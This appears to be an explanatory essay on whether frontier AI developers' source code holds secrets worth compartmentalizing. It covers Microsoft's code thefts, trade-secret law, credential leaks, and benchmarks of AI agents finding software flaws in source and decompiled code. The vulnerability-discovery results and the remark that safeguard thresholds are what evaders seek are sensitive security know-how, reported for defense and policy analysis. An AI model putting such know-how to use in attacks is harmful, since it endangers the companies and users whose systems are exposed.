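# Whether AI developers' source code holds secrets worth compartmentalizing

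## What would a thief find in an AI developer's source code?

Source code is the text that programmers write and computers run. At a frontier AI developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models, some of this code collects text from the web, some trains a model on that text across thousands of chips, some delivers the finished model to customers, and some runs the payroll. Programmers keep the code in repositories, which also store its history. Anyone who can read a repository can usually copy all of it, including lines deleted years ago.

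When an outsider copies a company's source code, the copy can help attackers break in or help a rival catch up. Microsoft was addressing the first harm when it said, after attackers read some of its source code, that the security of its products did not depend on keeping that code secret. Security researchers and leaders of AI companies are concerned with the second. They say that a frontier developer's code contains scarce training methods, some only a few lines long, and that their theft would give a rival progress that was expensive to make. A given file can matter a lot for one harm and not at all for the other, so it helps to know what files there are.

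### The code, in the order a model comes together

Closed developers do not show outsiders their repositories, so an inventory of source code has to rely on developers that describe or release their work. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, describes its engineering at length in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The Allen Institute for AI goes further and releases nearly everything behind its models, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olmo 3*. A closed frontier developer surely has more code than either and may arrange it differently, but its code has to do the same jobs.

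People often lump four things together as "the code". Code proper consists of instructions. Configuration files hold the settings for one particular run, such as which dataset to use and how many layers the model should have. Experiment logs record what happened in each run. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. The Olmo 3 release lists code, logs, datasets and models as separate items, and a developer can release one without another. *SwaFlow* (2026), an open suite of language models, includes the configuration of fine-tuning runs whose weights were not released. The four also differ in size. DeepSeek's larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights, which would fill about 800 gigabytes even at half a byte each, while the main settings of the run that produced them fit into a few paragraphs.

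The work starts with data. Programs collect documents, strip out the formatting, remove duplicates and discard text that looks worthless. DeepSeek's filters, for example, remove web text generated in batches from templates. DeepSeek had more than 32 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) left for training. Ettinger and colleagues released separate programs for processing the text, removing duplicates and specifying the mixture of training data.

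The thief would next find the architecture definition, which specifies what the model computes and how its layers connect. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model has 43 layers, each with 256 specialist sub-networks, or "experts". For each token, the model picks 6 experts in each layer, plus one that always runs. A design like this takes little code to specify.

The distributed training framework is a bigger component that splits the computation over many chips, keeps them synchronized, saves the state of the run at intervals and restarts it after a crash. The main training stages of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 chips, including time lost to crashes. The framework also contains the optimizer, the rule for adjusting the weights after each step. DeepSeek has published the main loop of its optimizer as nine lines of pseudocode. Much of the rest of the framework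 is widely shared. *SwaFlow* builds on an open-source training library, and *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) adapts a framework from the chip maker NVIDIA.

The source code also includes low-level chip code, made up of small programs called kernels that each run one operation as fast as possible on the hardware. DeepSeek wrote and then published a kernel that lets chips exchange data and calculate at the same time. It ran general workloads 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives that don't combine the two. In the company's later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), most layers need only 15 kernels to read a prompt and 11 to write the answer.

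All of this serves pre-training, in which a model takes in enormous datasets and learns to predict what comes next in a text, as the think tank CNAS (2026) explains. Post-training then refines the model, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. This requires reinforcement learning environments, each consisting of a task, a sealed-off computer (a sandbox) in which the model can try things, and a program that checks the result. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, every attempt gets a fresh sandbox, and the checker runs the finished work to test whether it functions correctly. The environment software can be generic. With the system in *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), a user names the dataset, the model and the surrounding tools in a configuration file, and the software handles everything else. This is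 less true at the scale of DeepSeek, which runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once on a single cluster.

Evaluations are the tests a developer runs on its models, and it uses them to decide, from experiments on small models, what to do in an expensive training run. This is hard because small models score no better than chance on some tasks. Ettinger and colleagues had to group similar tasks, devise substitute measures and drop noisy tests before small-scale results could guide them. An evaluation suite can therefore contain a fair amount of hard-won judgment about which experiments to trust, even if many of its tests are public.

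Serving software runs the finished model for customers. It schedules requests and stores intermediate results, so that when two prompts share an opening, it can reuse the computation for that part. Safeguards check the model's inputs and outputs, and block or flag misuse. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, as in a coding agent. A harness can be simple. DeepSeek tested its models' coding with one that offered a command line and a file editor and allowed at most 500 steps.

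The last category is ordinary product and office software, which covers apps, login pages, billing and internal dashboards and looks much like any other company's. Developers give some of this software away. On PyPI, the public index of Python packages, OpenAI publishes the library that customers use to call its models, a kit for building agents, a guardrails framework and the runtime of its coding agent Codex. But a published guardrails framework is different from the rules and thresholds that a company applies to its own traffic, which are what someone trying to evade the safeguards would want.

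The configuration files matter more than their size suggests, because they hold settings from the training recipe. This recipe is the combination of architecture, data mixture, settings and schedule that a developer uses to train a model, and much of it consists of numbers. For example, DeepSeek raised the learning rate of its smaller V4 model to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps, held it there for most of the run and then cut it to a tenth. It started with passages of about 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in stages to a million. A thief who had the framework but not the settings would have capable software but would still need to find the right settings by experiment. The logs would also help, because they include the attempts that failed.

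### Two kinds of loss

Someone who copied all of this could harm the developer in two ways. First, they could find a way to attack the product or the company. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, the code may help an attacker develop an exploit (a technique for taking advantage of a flaw), and passwords or keys left in the code may open other systems. Internal document stores may also hold network diagrams and test credentials, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Data from Information Repositories*. Second, they could learn how to build a better model.

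A leak at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was almost entirely of the first kind. An employee's repository on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, contained a key that xAI's servers accepted as proof of identity. GitGuardian, a firm that scans public code for exposed credentials, warned the employee on March 2, 2025, but the key still worked on April 30. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, it gave access to at least 60 fine-tuned or private models, including unreleased versions of the chatbot Grok and models that xAI appeared to have tuned on data from SpaceX and Tesla.

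The key itself would teach a rival nothing about how to train a model. The danger is that the rival could use it to query the company's private models. Once someone notices the theft, the company can easily fix the problem by cancelling the key, which disables every stolen copy.

For the second kind, consider a fix that DeepSeek made while training V4. The training loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, kept jumping. Returning to an earlier saved state helped only for a while, because the jumps came back. The engineers traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, and one of their two remedies was to cap certain numbers. Each expert computes two quantities from its input, a gate *g* and a linear part *u*, and multiplies *u* by a function of *g*, a combination with the technical name SwiGLU. DeepSeek put limits on both before multiplying:

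*g* → min(*g*, 10)

*u* → max(−10, min(*u*, 10))

In most programming languages that takes two short lines. DeepSeek found that the limits eliminated the extreme values and made training much steadier, without reducing performance. Its other remedy, which has the model choose its experts using slightly outdated weights, added about 20% to the running time while it was on, so DeepSeek used it only after a jump. Its engineers say they do not fully understand why either remedy works.

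The cap of 10 would help somebody about to train a similar model, but it is useless for breaking into DeepSeek's servers. A company can't revoke the number once a competitor has read it. This cap isn't secret, since DeepSeek published it and cites an earlier OpenAI publication for the technique. But it shows how small a useful piece of training knowledge can be, and how harmless it looks to a security engineer hunting for flaws.

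The two losses can overlap. A configuration file can contain both a learning rate and a carelessly pasted password, and a break-in that starts with a key can end with the theft of the training code. But they call for different remedies. A company can limit the first loss by fixing flaws and keeping credentials out of the code, which leaves a reader much less to work with. Such fixes don't address the second loss, because the code is valuable for how well it works.

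### What counts as an algorithmic insight

In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) listed "algorithmic secrets" as a target for theft alongside AI models, training datasets and hardware. "Algorithmic insights" is the better term, because some of the most important ones are now public. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organization RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), uses the term for new techniques, methods or design know-how that make AI systems materially more efficient, more capable, easier to deploy or better in some similar respect. The term covers both the idea and its practical implementation, but not weights or raw datasets. It also excludes general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has packaged it into its own implementation.

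They divide insights into three categories:

- **Training insights** improve a model before or during its main training. The transformer is the best-known published example. It is an architecture that relates the tokens of a text to one another directly, where older designs worked through them in sequence, and it makes good use of chips that do many calculations in parallel.
- **Post-training insights** improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer.
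- **Inference insights** make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. With speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them, which takes less time than having the large model write each one.

The boundaries between these categories are loose. The RAND study lists distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, under both training and inference. The third category is also broad, including harnesses and even ways of phrasing a prompt. By this definition, most of the inventory contains valuable know-how, from the data filters to software that ships with the product. What counts as valuable then depends on the meaning of "materially", and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately let each company decide which of its insights are worth protecting.

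A thief who steals a model's weights has a working model straight away, while one who steals a training method still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use it. But the method can improve every model the thief trains from then on. The damage from a stolen method therefore depends heavily on who the thief is. A criminal gang could do little with it except sell it, while a well-funded rival could use it in its next training run.

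### Compartments and enclaves

Compartmentalization means dividing information so that each person and system can reach only the parts their work needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary company in which one team has a recipe that needs far less computation than competitors' methods. Dr. Chen, a researcher on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen saves it to her laptop. An attacker who takes over any of those employees' accounts gets the recipe. With compartments, the head of the training team sends Chen only a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. She can still do her job, and an attacker who takes over her account gets the summary but not the recipe.

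The example also shows that protecting the code is only part of the task, because the same recipe is in internal documents and in the memories of developers, who can talk about it. The strictest measures in the RAND study therefore go well beyond computers and include separate buildings and limits on travel.

An enclave enforces a compartment for code by keeping the most sensitive material in a separate repository and computing environment, with its own access list and monitoring. To use a training method, engineers have to load it onto the machines that do the training, and the configuration files and logs on those machines can reveal the method about as well as the source code can. Locking the repository would therefore protect very little if the cluster were left open. An enclave that held the company's entire codebase would also fail, because nearly every engineer would need access to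 work, and a thief could then start from nearly any engineer's account.

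## Why did Microsoft say its source code need not be secret?

Intruders read some of Microsoft's source code in at least three attacks between 2020 and 2024. After the first two, the company said its source code need not be secret, but it did not repeat this when it disclosed the third.

### Three thefts

The first attack came through SolarWinds, whose Orion software many large organizations use to manage their networks. Attackers tampered with Orion's updates and gained access to customers who installed them, including Microsoft. On December 31, 2020, Microsoft (2020) disclosed that the intruders had used one internal account to view code in a number of repositories. The account had no permission to change code, and Microsoft found no changes. Microsoft explained that it was not alarmed because it practices inner source, which means letting most engineers in a company read most of its code,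 as open-source projects do. It therefore did "not rely on the secrecy of source code for the security of products".

Microsoft (2021) reported in February that the intruders first opened a file in late November 2020 and were still trying, without success, to get back in in early January. They viewed only a few files in nearly all the repositories they accessed, and found those files by searching. The code they downloaded, from a small number of repositories, included parts of the cloud platform Azure, the device-management service Intune and the email server Exchange. The Stack, a technology news site, stressed that this code included details of how Azure authenticates customers.

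The search terms showed that the intruders were looking for passwords and keys. Microsoft forbids its programmers to put these in code. It checked current and older versions of the repositories and found no credentials that worked on its live systems. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Affirms Solorigate Attackers Saw Azure, Intune and Exchange Source Code* (2021) gives the ban on putting passwords and keys in code as the reason Microsoft did not consider the viewing of its source code a general security risk.

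The second theft, in March 2022, was much more public. Lapsus$, an extortion group that bought or tricked its way into employees' accounts, announced that it had Microsoft's code. The Quint, an Indian news site, reported the group's claim to have about 90% of the code for Bing Maps and 45% of the code for the search engine Bing and the voice assistant Cortana. Microsoft (2022) gave no percentages. It said that the group had compromised a single account with limited access, and that the group's boasting had helped its security team interrupt the theft partway through. It also said that viewing source code "does not lead to elevation of risk". But in the same post, Microsoft said the group usually searched code repositories for exposed credentials. The reassurance therefore makes sense only for code that contains no working credentials.

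The third group, Midnight Blizzard, had broken into Microsoft before. It belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and Microsoft had earlier identified it, under the name Nobelium, as the group behind the SolarWinds attack. This time it used a password spray, trying likely passwords on many accounts. Microsoft's *Annual Report 10-K* (2026) dates the start of the attack to late November 2023, when the group got into an old test account and, from there, into company email. Microsoft noticed the attack on January 12, 2024.

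In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used information from the stolen emails to access some source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the emails contained passwords or other secrets that customers had exchanged with Microsoft. Fortune's *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (2024) reported that the company was still trying to remove the intruders.

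Microsoft now warned that the group might be using the information it had obtained "to accumulate a picture of areas to attack". That information included emails and credentials as well as code, so Microsoft did not withdraw its earlier claim by giving this warning. It did not say why it left the claim out.

### The argument, step by step

Microsoft's explanation takes up only a few sentences. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

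1. Under inner source, thousands of employees can read the code.
2. An attacker who takes over one of their accounts can read it too. The company should therefore plan as if attackers already have it.
3. The products must then be safe against someone who knows the code. Their safety has to come from keys that are not in the code, from limits on what each account can do, and from testing that finds flaws before attackers do.
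4. If the company has managed this, reading the code gives an attacker no power that they didn't already have.

For example, when a user signs in to a cloud service, the service checks the password and issues a token, a digital pass with a signature that other servers can verify. The code that verifies the signature can be public, because an attacker needs the signing key to forge a token.

Attackers do target these keys. The SolarWinds intruders stole signing certificates from organizations they had broken into and forged tokens with them, according to The Stack. In 2023 a group linked to the Chinese state obtained one of Microsoft's own signing keys and used it to access the email of more than 20 customers, including the US State Department. The US Cyber Safety Review Board blamed a series of failures in Microsoft's security practices and cloud controls, according to *CSRB*, Duo's account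 of the board's inquiry. These attacks support the idea that a key matters more than the code around it, but they also show that Microsoft did not always protect the keys on which its argument for inner source depends.

The testing in step 3 is harder still. A company can list its keys and secure them, but it can't list flaws it hasn't found, and it may leave some known flaws unfixed. ProPublica reported that Andrew Harris, a Microsoft employee, identified a serious flaw, pressed the company to act, and left in frustration in August 2020. The SolarWinds attackers used that flaw to take sensitive data from US federal agencies.

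### Where the idea comes from

The principle is much older than software. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published an article, *La Cryptographie militaire*, that listed six requirements for a cipher system an army could use for years. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.

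Kerckhoffs used "the system" to mean the tables, codebooks and machines used to encipher messages. The key was separate, and his third requirement was that correspondents should be able to change it whenever they liked. He reasoned about officers much as Microsoft did about engineers. He argued that if too many people held a system that had to stay secret, the army could lose the secret in any battle in which one of them fought, even if nobody took bribes. He thought this alone was reason enough for the French army to give up the codebook it was using.

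According to the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, the principle is still one of the main rules for designing cryptographic systems. Official guidance applies it to computer security in general under the name "open design". For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology advises in its guide to server security that a system's security should not depend on keeping its implementation secret.

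Kerckhoffs went further. He wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that it could teach openly in military schools and that neighboring countries could copy if they wished. Sharing the method was safe because its only purpose was to protect messages, and France's messages would be just as unreadable if Germany used the same cipher. An AI developer with a valuable training method, however, would lose out by letting others copy it.

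### The critics of 2021 and the reply

Microsoft's first statement surprised some security specialists. Andrew Fife of Cycode, an Israeli company that protects source code, called the code "the architectural blueprint of how the software is built" in a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. He argued that attacks are much easier to devise with the blueprint. In its post *Why Microsoft’s Latest SolarWinds Admission Can’t Be Ignored*, Cycode feared that the intrusion had been reconnaissance for a bigger operation. The post also offered readers a free security assessment of their repositories, so Cycode had something to gain from the alarm, but that doesn't make the concern wrong.

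Matt Tait, a security researcher who used to work for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, answered the critics on Twitter. SC Media's *Microsoft doesn’t treat its source code like a trade secret* quotes him as saying that having the code makes reverse-engineering "a bit easier", but that hackers already take Microsoft's products apart to look for bugs. He added that Microsoft already gives dozens of governments controlled access to parts of its code. If so, a security plan that assumed only Microsoft employees could see the code would have been wrong even before any theft.

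Tait's reply is a good argument for planning for attackers who know the code, but a weaker one for the claim that reading the code adds no risk, since "a bit easier" still means some added risk. It is also stronger for Exchange, which anyone can buy and study, than for Azure, where much of the code runs only on Microsoft's own servers and outsiders can't take it apart. Attackers who steal that code may learn a good deal that they could not have learned otherwise.

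The disagreement gets smaller if one reads Microsoft's statement as a design goal. Microsoft said that its threat models (its working descriptions of what attackers know and can do) assume knowledge of the code. This describes a standard its engineers are supposed to meet, but doesn't show that they met it. Microsoft did report two findings about the SolarWinds intrusion: the code it checked had no live credentials, and nobody had altered the code or the systems that turn it into finished products. But neither finding measures how much the code would help someone looking for flaws. That depends on what attackers have managed to do with stolen code, which the next section examines.

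Microsoft's lawyers have also been more cautious than its security team. In the 2026 annual report, Microsoft told investors that unauthorized access to its source code "increases the security risks" it faces, which is hard to reconcile with its 2022 statement. Both are official company positions, but the annual report is weak evidence of what Microsoft's engineers believe, because companies use this part of the report to list nearly everything that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits.

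### Code as a trade secret

Commercially, Microsoft does treat its source code like a trade secret, contrary to SC Media's headline. In its annual report for 2005, Microsoft (2005) called source code "the most significant asset we own" and said that it took significant measures to keep large portions of it secret. It warned that if the code leaked, it could lose legal protection and others could more easily copy what its products do. The 2026 report has much the same warning. None of this contradicts Microsoft's statements after the thefts, which were about the risk from intruders rather than competitors.

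Under US law, information counts as a trade secret only if it is secret, its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it, and it has economic value because others don't have it. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, which covers the case of former Google engineer Linwei Ding, describes this test. The more people a company lets into its code through inner source, the easier it is for a defendant to argue that the company didn't take reasonable measures to protect it.

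Ding's lawyers made this argument. Prosecutors said he copied more than a thousand internal documents to a personal account between 2022 and 2023. The trial concerned over a hundred of them, which described how Google builds and connects the chips in its AI supercomputers. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that the defense told the jury more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the documents. Some had no confidentiality notice, and Google had published some of the information in patents. The prosecution could point to the guards, cameras and badge-controlled doors described in the US Department of Justice's *Indictment*.

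The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge later threw out the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft, according to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The espionage counts required proof that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state when he took the files. The judge doubted that a reasonable jury could have found this, at a hearing described in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Ding is appealing.

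Wide access therefore did not defeat the case. This fits an earlier ruling by the federal appeals court that covers California, in a case about DuPont's process for making a white pigment. Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* explains that the government had to prove only that DuPont had taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets, not that nothing had ever leaked. The court also held that the fine details of a process can be a trade secret even when some information about it is public. This matters for AI developers because their methods often combine published ideas with unpublished settings.

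But the Ding verdict did not clearly favor open access either. Ding's lawyers say the jury did not find 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets proven, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026), which would leave 15. The jury may have rejected the 97 because too many people could open them, because the patents had already disclosed them, or for some other reason.

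In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, Robert Counihan, Matthew Damm and Noah Solowiejczyk, who advise AI companies at the law firm Fenwick, recommend that companies compartmentalize their code, data and systems by role. This is close to the opposite of inner source. A company could follow the advice for a few valuable files and leave the rest open, since it can claim each piece of information as a separate trade secret.

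Even a strong claim helps only against people a court can reach, such as a departing engineer or a competitor with business in the United States, so it would not have helped against Midnight Blizzard.

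## Does stolen source code help attackers break in?

Outsiders can't check what the SolarWinds intruders learned from Microsoft's code, but there is more public evidence about other leaks. In 2004 someone found a browser flaw by reading leaked Windows code. After the thefts from LastPass in 2022 and F5 in 2025, the material stored with the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

### Windows, LastPass and F5

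On February 12, 2004, Microsoft learned that parts of the source code for Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4.0 were circulating on the internet. Microsoft (2004) said the leak did not come from a break-in at the company. BetaNews' *First Exploit Surfaces from Leaked Windows Code* (2004) traced it to Mainsoft, a partner that used the code to bring Windows programs to Unix computers. By then the code was three and a half years old.

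Within days, an anonymous programmer announced a flaw in the Internet Explorer 5 browser that could let an attacker take control of a computer. eWeek's *First Fallout from Code Leak Hits the Web* reported that the programmer had found the flaw by reading the leaked code and had noted that Internet Explorer 6 did not have it. Microsoft replied that its staff had already discovered the flaw and fixed it in the latest release. But IT World Canada reported that millions of people still used the vulnerable versions, and Microsoft advised them to upgrade.

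This case suggests that reading source code can add risk, since someone used the code to find a serious flaw in less than a week. But most of the remaining danger came from people who had not installed a fix that already existed.

Security experts expected the leak to expose few other weaknesses, because the code was old and only a fragment of Windows. But eWeek's *Leaked Code Still Could Bear Malicious Fruit* reported that many legitimate researchers refused to look at the code for fear of legal trouble with Microsoft, while malicious hackers started studying it at once. Attackers therefore knew more about the code than the researchers most likely to report its flaws.

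LastPass makes software that stores customers' passwords in encrypted vaults. In 2022 an attacker got into its development environment and copied source code and technical documentation. According to the encyclopedia article *2022 LastPass data breach*, the attacker also got an encrypted copy of the key that protected backups of customer data. Uptycs' *LastPass security breaches 2022* reports that LastPass built a new development environment, changed the credentials its teams had stored in plain text, replaced exposed certificates and closed the incident.

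The same attacker then used information from the first intrusion to compromise a senior engineer's home computer and reach an internal vault that held more keys. The UK's data protection regulator found that this gave the attacker a backup database and copies of some customers' vault data, part of it unencrypted. Neither account mentions a flaw that the attacker found by reading LastPass's code. The damage came from keys and from information about how the company worked, some of which the attacker had taken along with the code.

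The F5 breach is harder to judge. Companies and governments use F5's BIG-IP products to manage and secure traffic to their applications. F5 discovered the intrusion on August 9, 2025 and disclosed it on October 15. The intruders had taken parts of the BIG-IP source code and details of some vulnerabilities that F5 was still working on, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025). According to later reports, the intruders were linked to China and had been in the network for a year or more.

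The US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an emergency directive the same day. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), from the US program that approves cloud services for government use, quotes CISA's warning that the stolen code could give the intruders "a technical advantage" in finding unknown flaws and building attacks on F5's products. Cloud providers had one week to patch their F5 devices or otherwise protect them. F5 said at the time that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting undisclosed critical flaws, according to a notice from NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity center.

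F5 thought that one of the flaws it disclosed and patched in October 2025 could only knock a system offline. In March 2026 it announced that attackers were using the flaw to run their own code on systems, and it raised the flaw's severity score from 7.5 to 9.8 out of 10 (NCSC New Zealand, *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager*, 2026; Help Net Security, *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)*, 2026). The October patch blocks this attack, but customers who install the most urgent patches first may well have put it off.

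The timing is consistent with the thieves having used the stolen files, but F5's advisory doesn't say when the exploitation began, and Help Net Security doesn't connect it to those files. Other attackers could have learned about the flaw from the public patch. Such uncertainty is typical because attackers seldom explain how they found a flaw, though the programmer in 2004 did. Without an explanation, a flaw found in stolen code usually can't be distinguished from one found another way. The shortage of proven cases is therefore only weak evidence that stolen code is harmless.

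The notes on unpatched flaws were probably the more urgent loss for F5, because a thief who has them doesn't need to search for those flaws. But a note becomes useless against any customer who installs the fix, while the code can still help a patient reader find flaws that nobody has listed.

### Passwords and keys left in the code

An attacker who wants to exploit a flaw has to find it, work out how to use it and reach a system that still has it. A working password or key saves all that effort. The SolarWinds intruders searched Microsoft's code for credentials, and Lapsus$ usually did the same with its victims' code.

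Programmers leave credentials in code because it's convenient. A program that reads from a database has to log in, and the quickest way to set this up is to write the password into the code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that official setup guides sometimes tell people to do this. Guides for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, often show users how to put keys in a configuration file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different credentials in such files on public GitHub in 2025.

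The firm counted 28.65 million newly exposed credentials in public code on GitHub that year, 34% more than the year before. About 1.28 million of them were for AI services, up 81%. For a while, AI coding tools made the problem worse. In August 2025, changes that programmers made with Anthropic's Claude Code exposed 31 credentials per thousand changes, about 2.4 times the rate for changes people made alone. By December the rate had fallen to 13, roughly the human level.

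These are counts of exposed credentials, not break-ins, and GitGuardian sells tools for finding them. Many of the 28.65 million have surely expired or never opened anything important. But when GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Nobody has a comparable count of flaws that attackers found by reading stolen code. Still, working credentials are plentiful and take little skill to use, so they are very likely the most common way a code leak leads to a break-in.

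Making a repository private doesn't keep credentials out of it, and may encourage programmers to leave them there. GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It says programmers are less careful when they expect no outsiders to look. Internal repositories may also contain more of the software that runs a company's own systems, which needs credentials. Either way, a thief who gets into private code has a good chance of finding a credential there.

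In October 2025, for example, a criminal group took 570 gigabytes of data from 28,000 repositories belonging to the consulting business of the software company Red Hat. According to GitGuardian, the files included passwords, access keys and network details of Red Hat's clients, and the theft affected about 800 organizations. The group claimed that it used the credentials to get into clients' systems.

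A company that finds credentials in its source code has to remove them, issue new ones that its programs fetch from a protected store when they run, and cancel the old ones. Deleting them from the code is not enough, because the repository keeps earlier versions and the same credential is usually stored elsewhere too. When GitGuardian analyzed data from an attack on thousands of programmers' machines, it found each working credential in about eight places on the same machine. Replacing a credential is tedious because the old one may be built into several systems that will stop working without it, so many teams put it off.

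Closing a repository also wouldn't protect credentials that were never in the code. In GitGuardian's data, 28% of incidents involved credentials found only in chat messages, support tickets, shared documents and similar places. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of these incidents as critical, compared with 43.7% of those found only in code.

### What AI changes

Removing credentials from source code still leaves the flaws in the code. Until recently, searching a large stolen codebase for those flaws took skilled people months. AI models have greatly reduced the labor needed for such a search, both for the thief and for the company.

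AI models are good at reproducing known flaws in a program when they have its source code. The CyberGym test measures this by giving an AI agent the source code of a real program and asking it to reproduce a known flaw. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that Claude Code, running the model GLM-5.3, succeeded on 84.5% of the tasks. Anthropic has stopped reporting CyberGym results for its new models because the test has become too easy.

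Customers of closed software get the compiled program, not the source code. Compiling translates the source into machine instructions and drops the programmers' comments and often the names of functions (the small units that make up a program). Analysts use tools called disassemblers and decompilers to turn the compiled program back into something they can read. If models can find flaws in the recovered code, keeping the source secret protects much less.

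*ASSEMBLAGE-DEEPHISTORY* (Liu, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2026) compared how well five models found flaws in original source code and in code that a decompiler had reconstructed from the compiled program. The models saw sets of five functions and had to pick the one with a known flaw. When they also got a description of the flaw and its fix, the three strongest models picked the right function 87% to 88% of the time from source code and 75% to 82% from decompiled code. The two smaller models' accuracy fell much more, from 79% and 85% with source code to 52% and 61% with decompiled code.

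Without a description, all five models did little better than chance on either kind of code. However, they only had to choose from a few pieces of text. They could not run the program, follow a suspicion into another file or test a guess, which is how agents find flaws. The programs were also open source, so the models may have seen the original code in training, which could have made the compiled versions easier.

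Tests on commercial software avoid that last problem. In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) built an agent that looks for flaws in compiled Windows programs. It found all 64 vulnerable functions in a set of test components. The ordinary coding agents Codex and Claude Code found 61 and 49, and no conventional analysis tool found more than 35. Without extra tools, the ordinary agents never proved a find by triggering the flaw, while the specialized agent did so in 67.5% of cases. During the project, Lee and colleagues reported 39 previously unknown flaws to Microsoft, which paid them $203,000 in rewards.

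Members of the same team then ran a much larger test with newer models. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave agents compiled parts of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and no hint about where to look. The agents found 146 previously unknown flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months after the one they had studied. Model usage cost about $53,500, or roughly $370 per flaw. A crash proves that a flaw is real, but not that an attacker could use it to take over a computer, so fewer than 146 would be useful in a break-in.

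Kim and colleagues also tested the agent with less information. Microsoft lets anyone download files with the names of many functions in Windows. Without these names, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 37% fewer flaws, and without a disassembler it found 67% fewer. Source code contains the names and much more, so it would presumably have helped further. But none of the agents had the source, so the experiment didn't measure how much.

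A model can also reconstruct plausible source code from a compiled program. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers had their model do this, then search the reconstruction for flaws and check them against the original program. The model found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems this way.

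### Closing the code to gain time

Some organizations have decided to hide their code. On April 14, 2026, Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, announced that it would stop publishing its main product's code, after doing so for five years. Pumfleet (2026), in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, compared publishing code to handing attackers "the blueprints to the vault", now that AI could scan all the code for weaknesses. Pumfleet admitted that closing the code was not a perfect solution.

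It's not clear how much Cal.com gained by closing its code. It's FOSS, a site about open-source software, pointed out that the company had already rewritten core parts of its live product, including its login code, so the public version was an imperfect guide to the real one. Closing the code therefore took less away from attackers than the announcement might suggest, but old copies of the public code will also be less useful to them than if the two versions had been identical.

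NHS England, which runs the English health service, went further and told staff to make all source code repositories private by default from May 11, 2026, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). Willison's *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* (2026) links the decision to flaws that the NHS learned about through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for securing important software with its Mythos model. The blog post *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026) objects that others had already copied the code and that AI tools could examine compiled programs and live websites anyway.

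Three days after the NHS deadline, the UK's Government Digital Service advised departments to keep their code open by default. In its guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, the agency accepts that source code saves attackers some time and that AI may increase the saving. But it considers the advantage incremental compared with the flaws themselves and how quickly they are fixed, and warns that a private repository can make a team feel less urgency about fixing them. It advises departments that want to close some code to first write down who the attacker is, what publication would add and how this could lead to harm.

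The best argument for secrecy is that it gives the defender a head start. If a company and its attackers have equally good models, the company can run its model on the source code, with all its names, comments and history, while the attackers have less to work with. The company should then find more flaws for the same money and can fix many of them before anyone else notices. The results from Liu and colleagues and from Kim and colleagues both suggest that this advantage exists. It only helps a company that searches its code and fixes what it finds, and it shrinks a great deal once someone steals the code.

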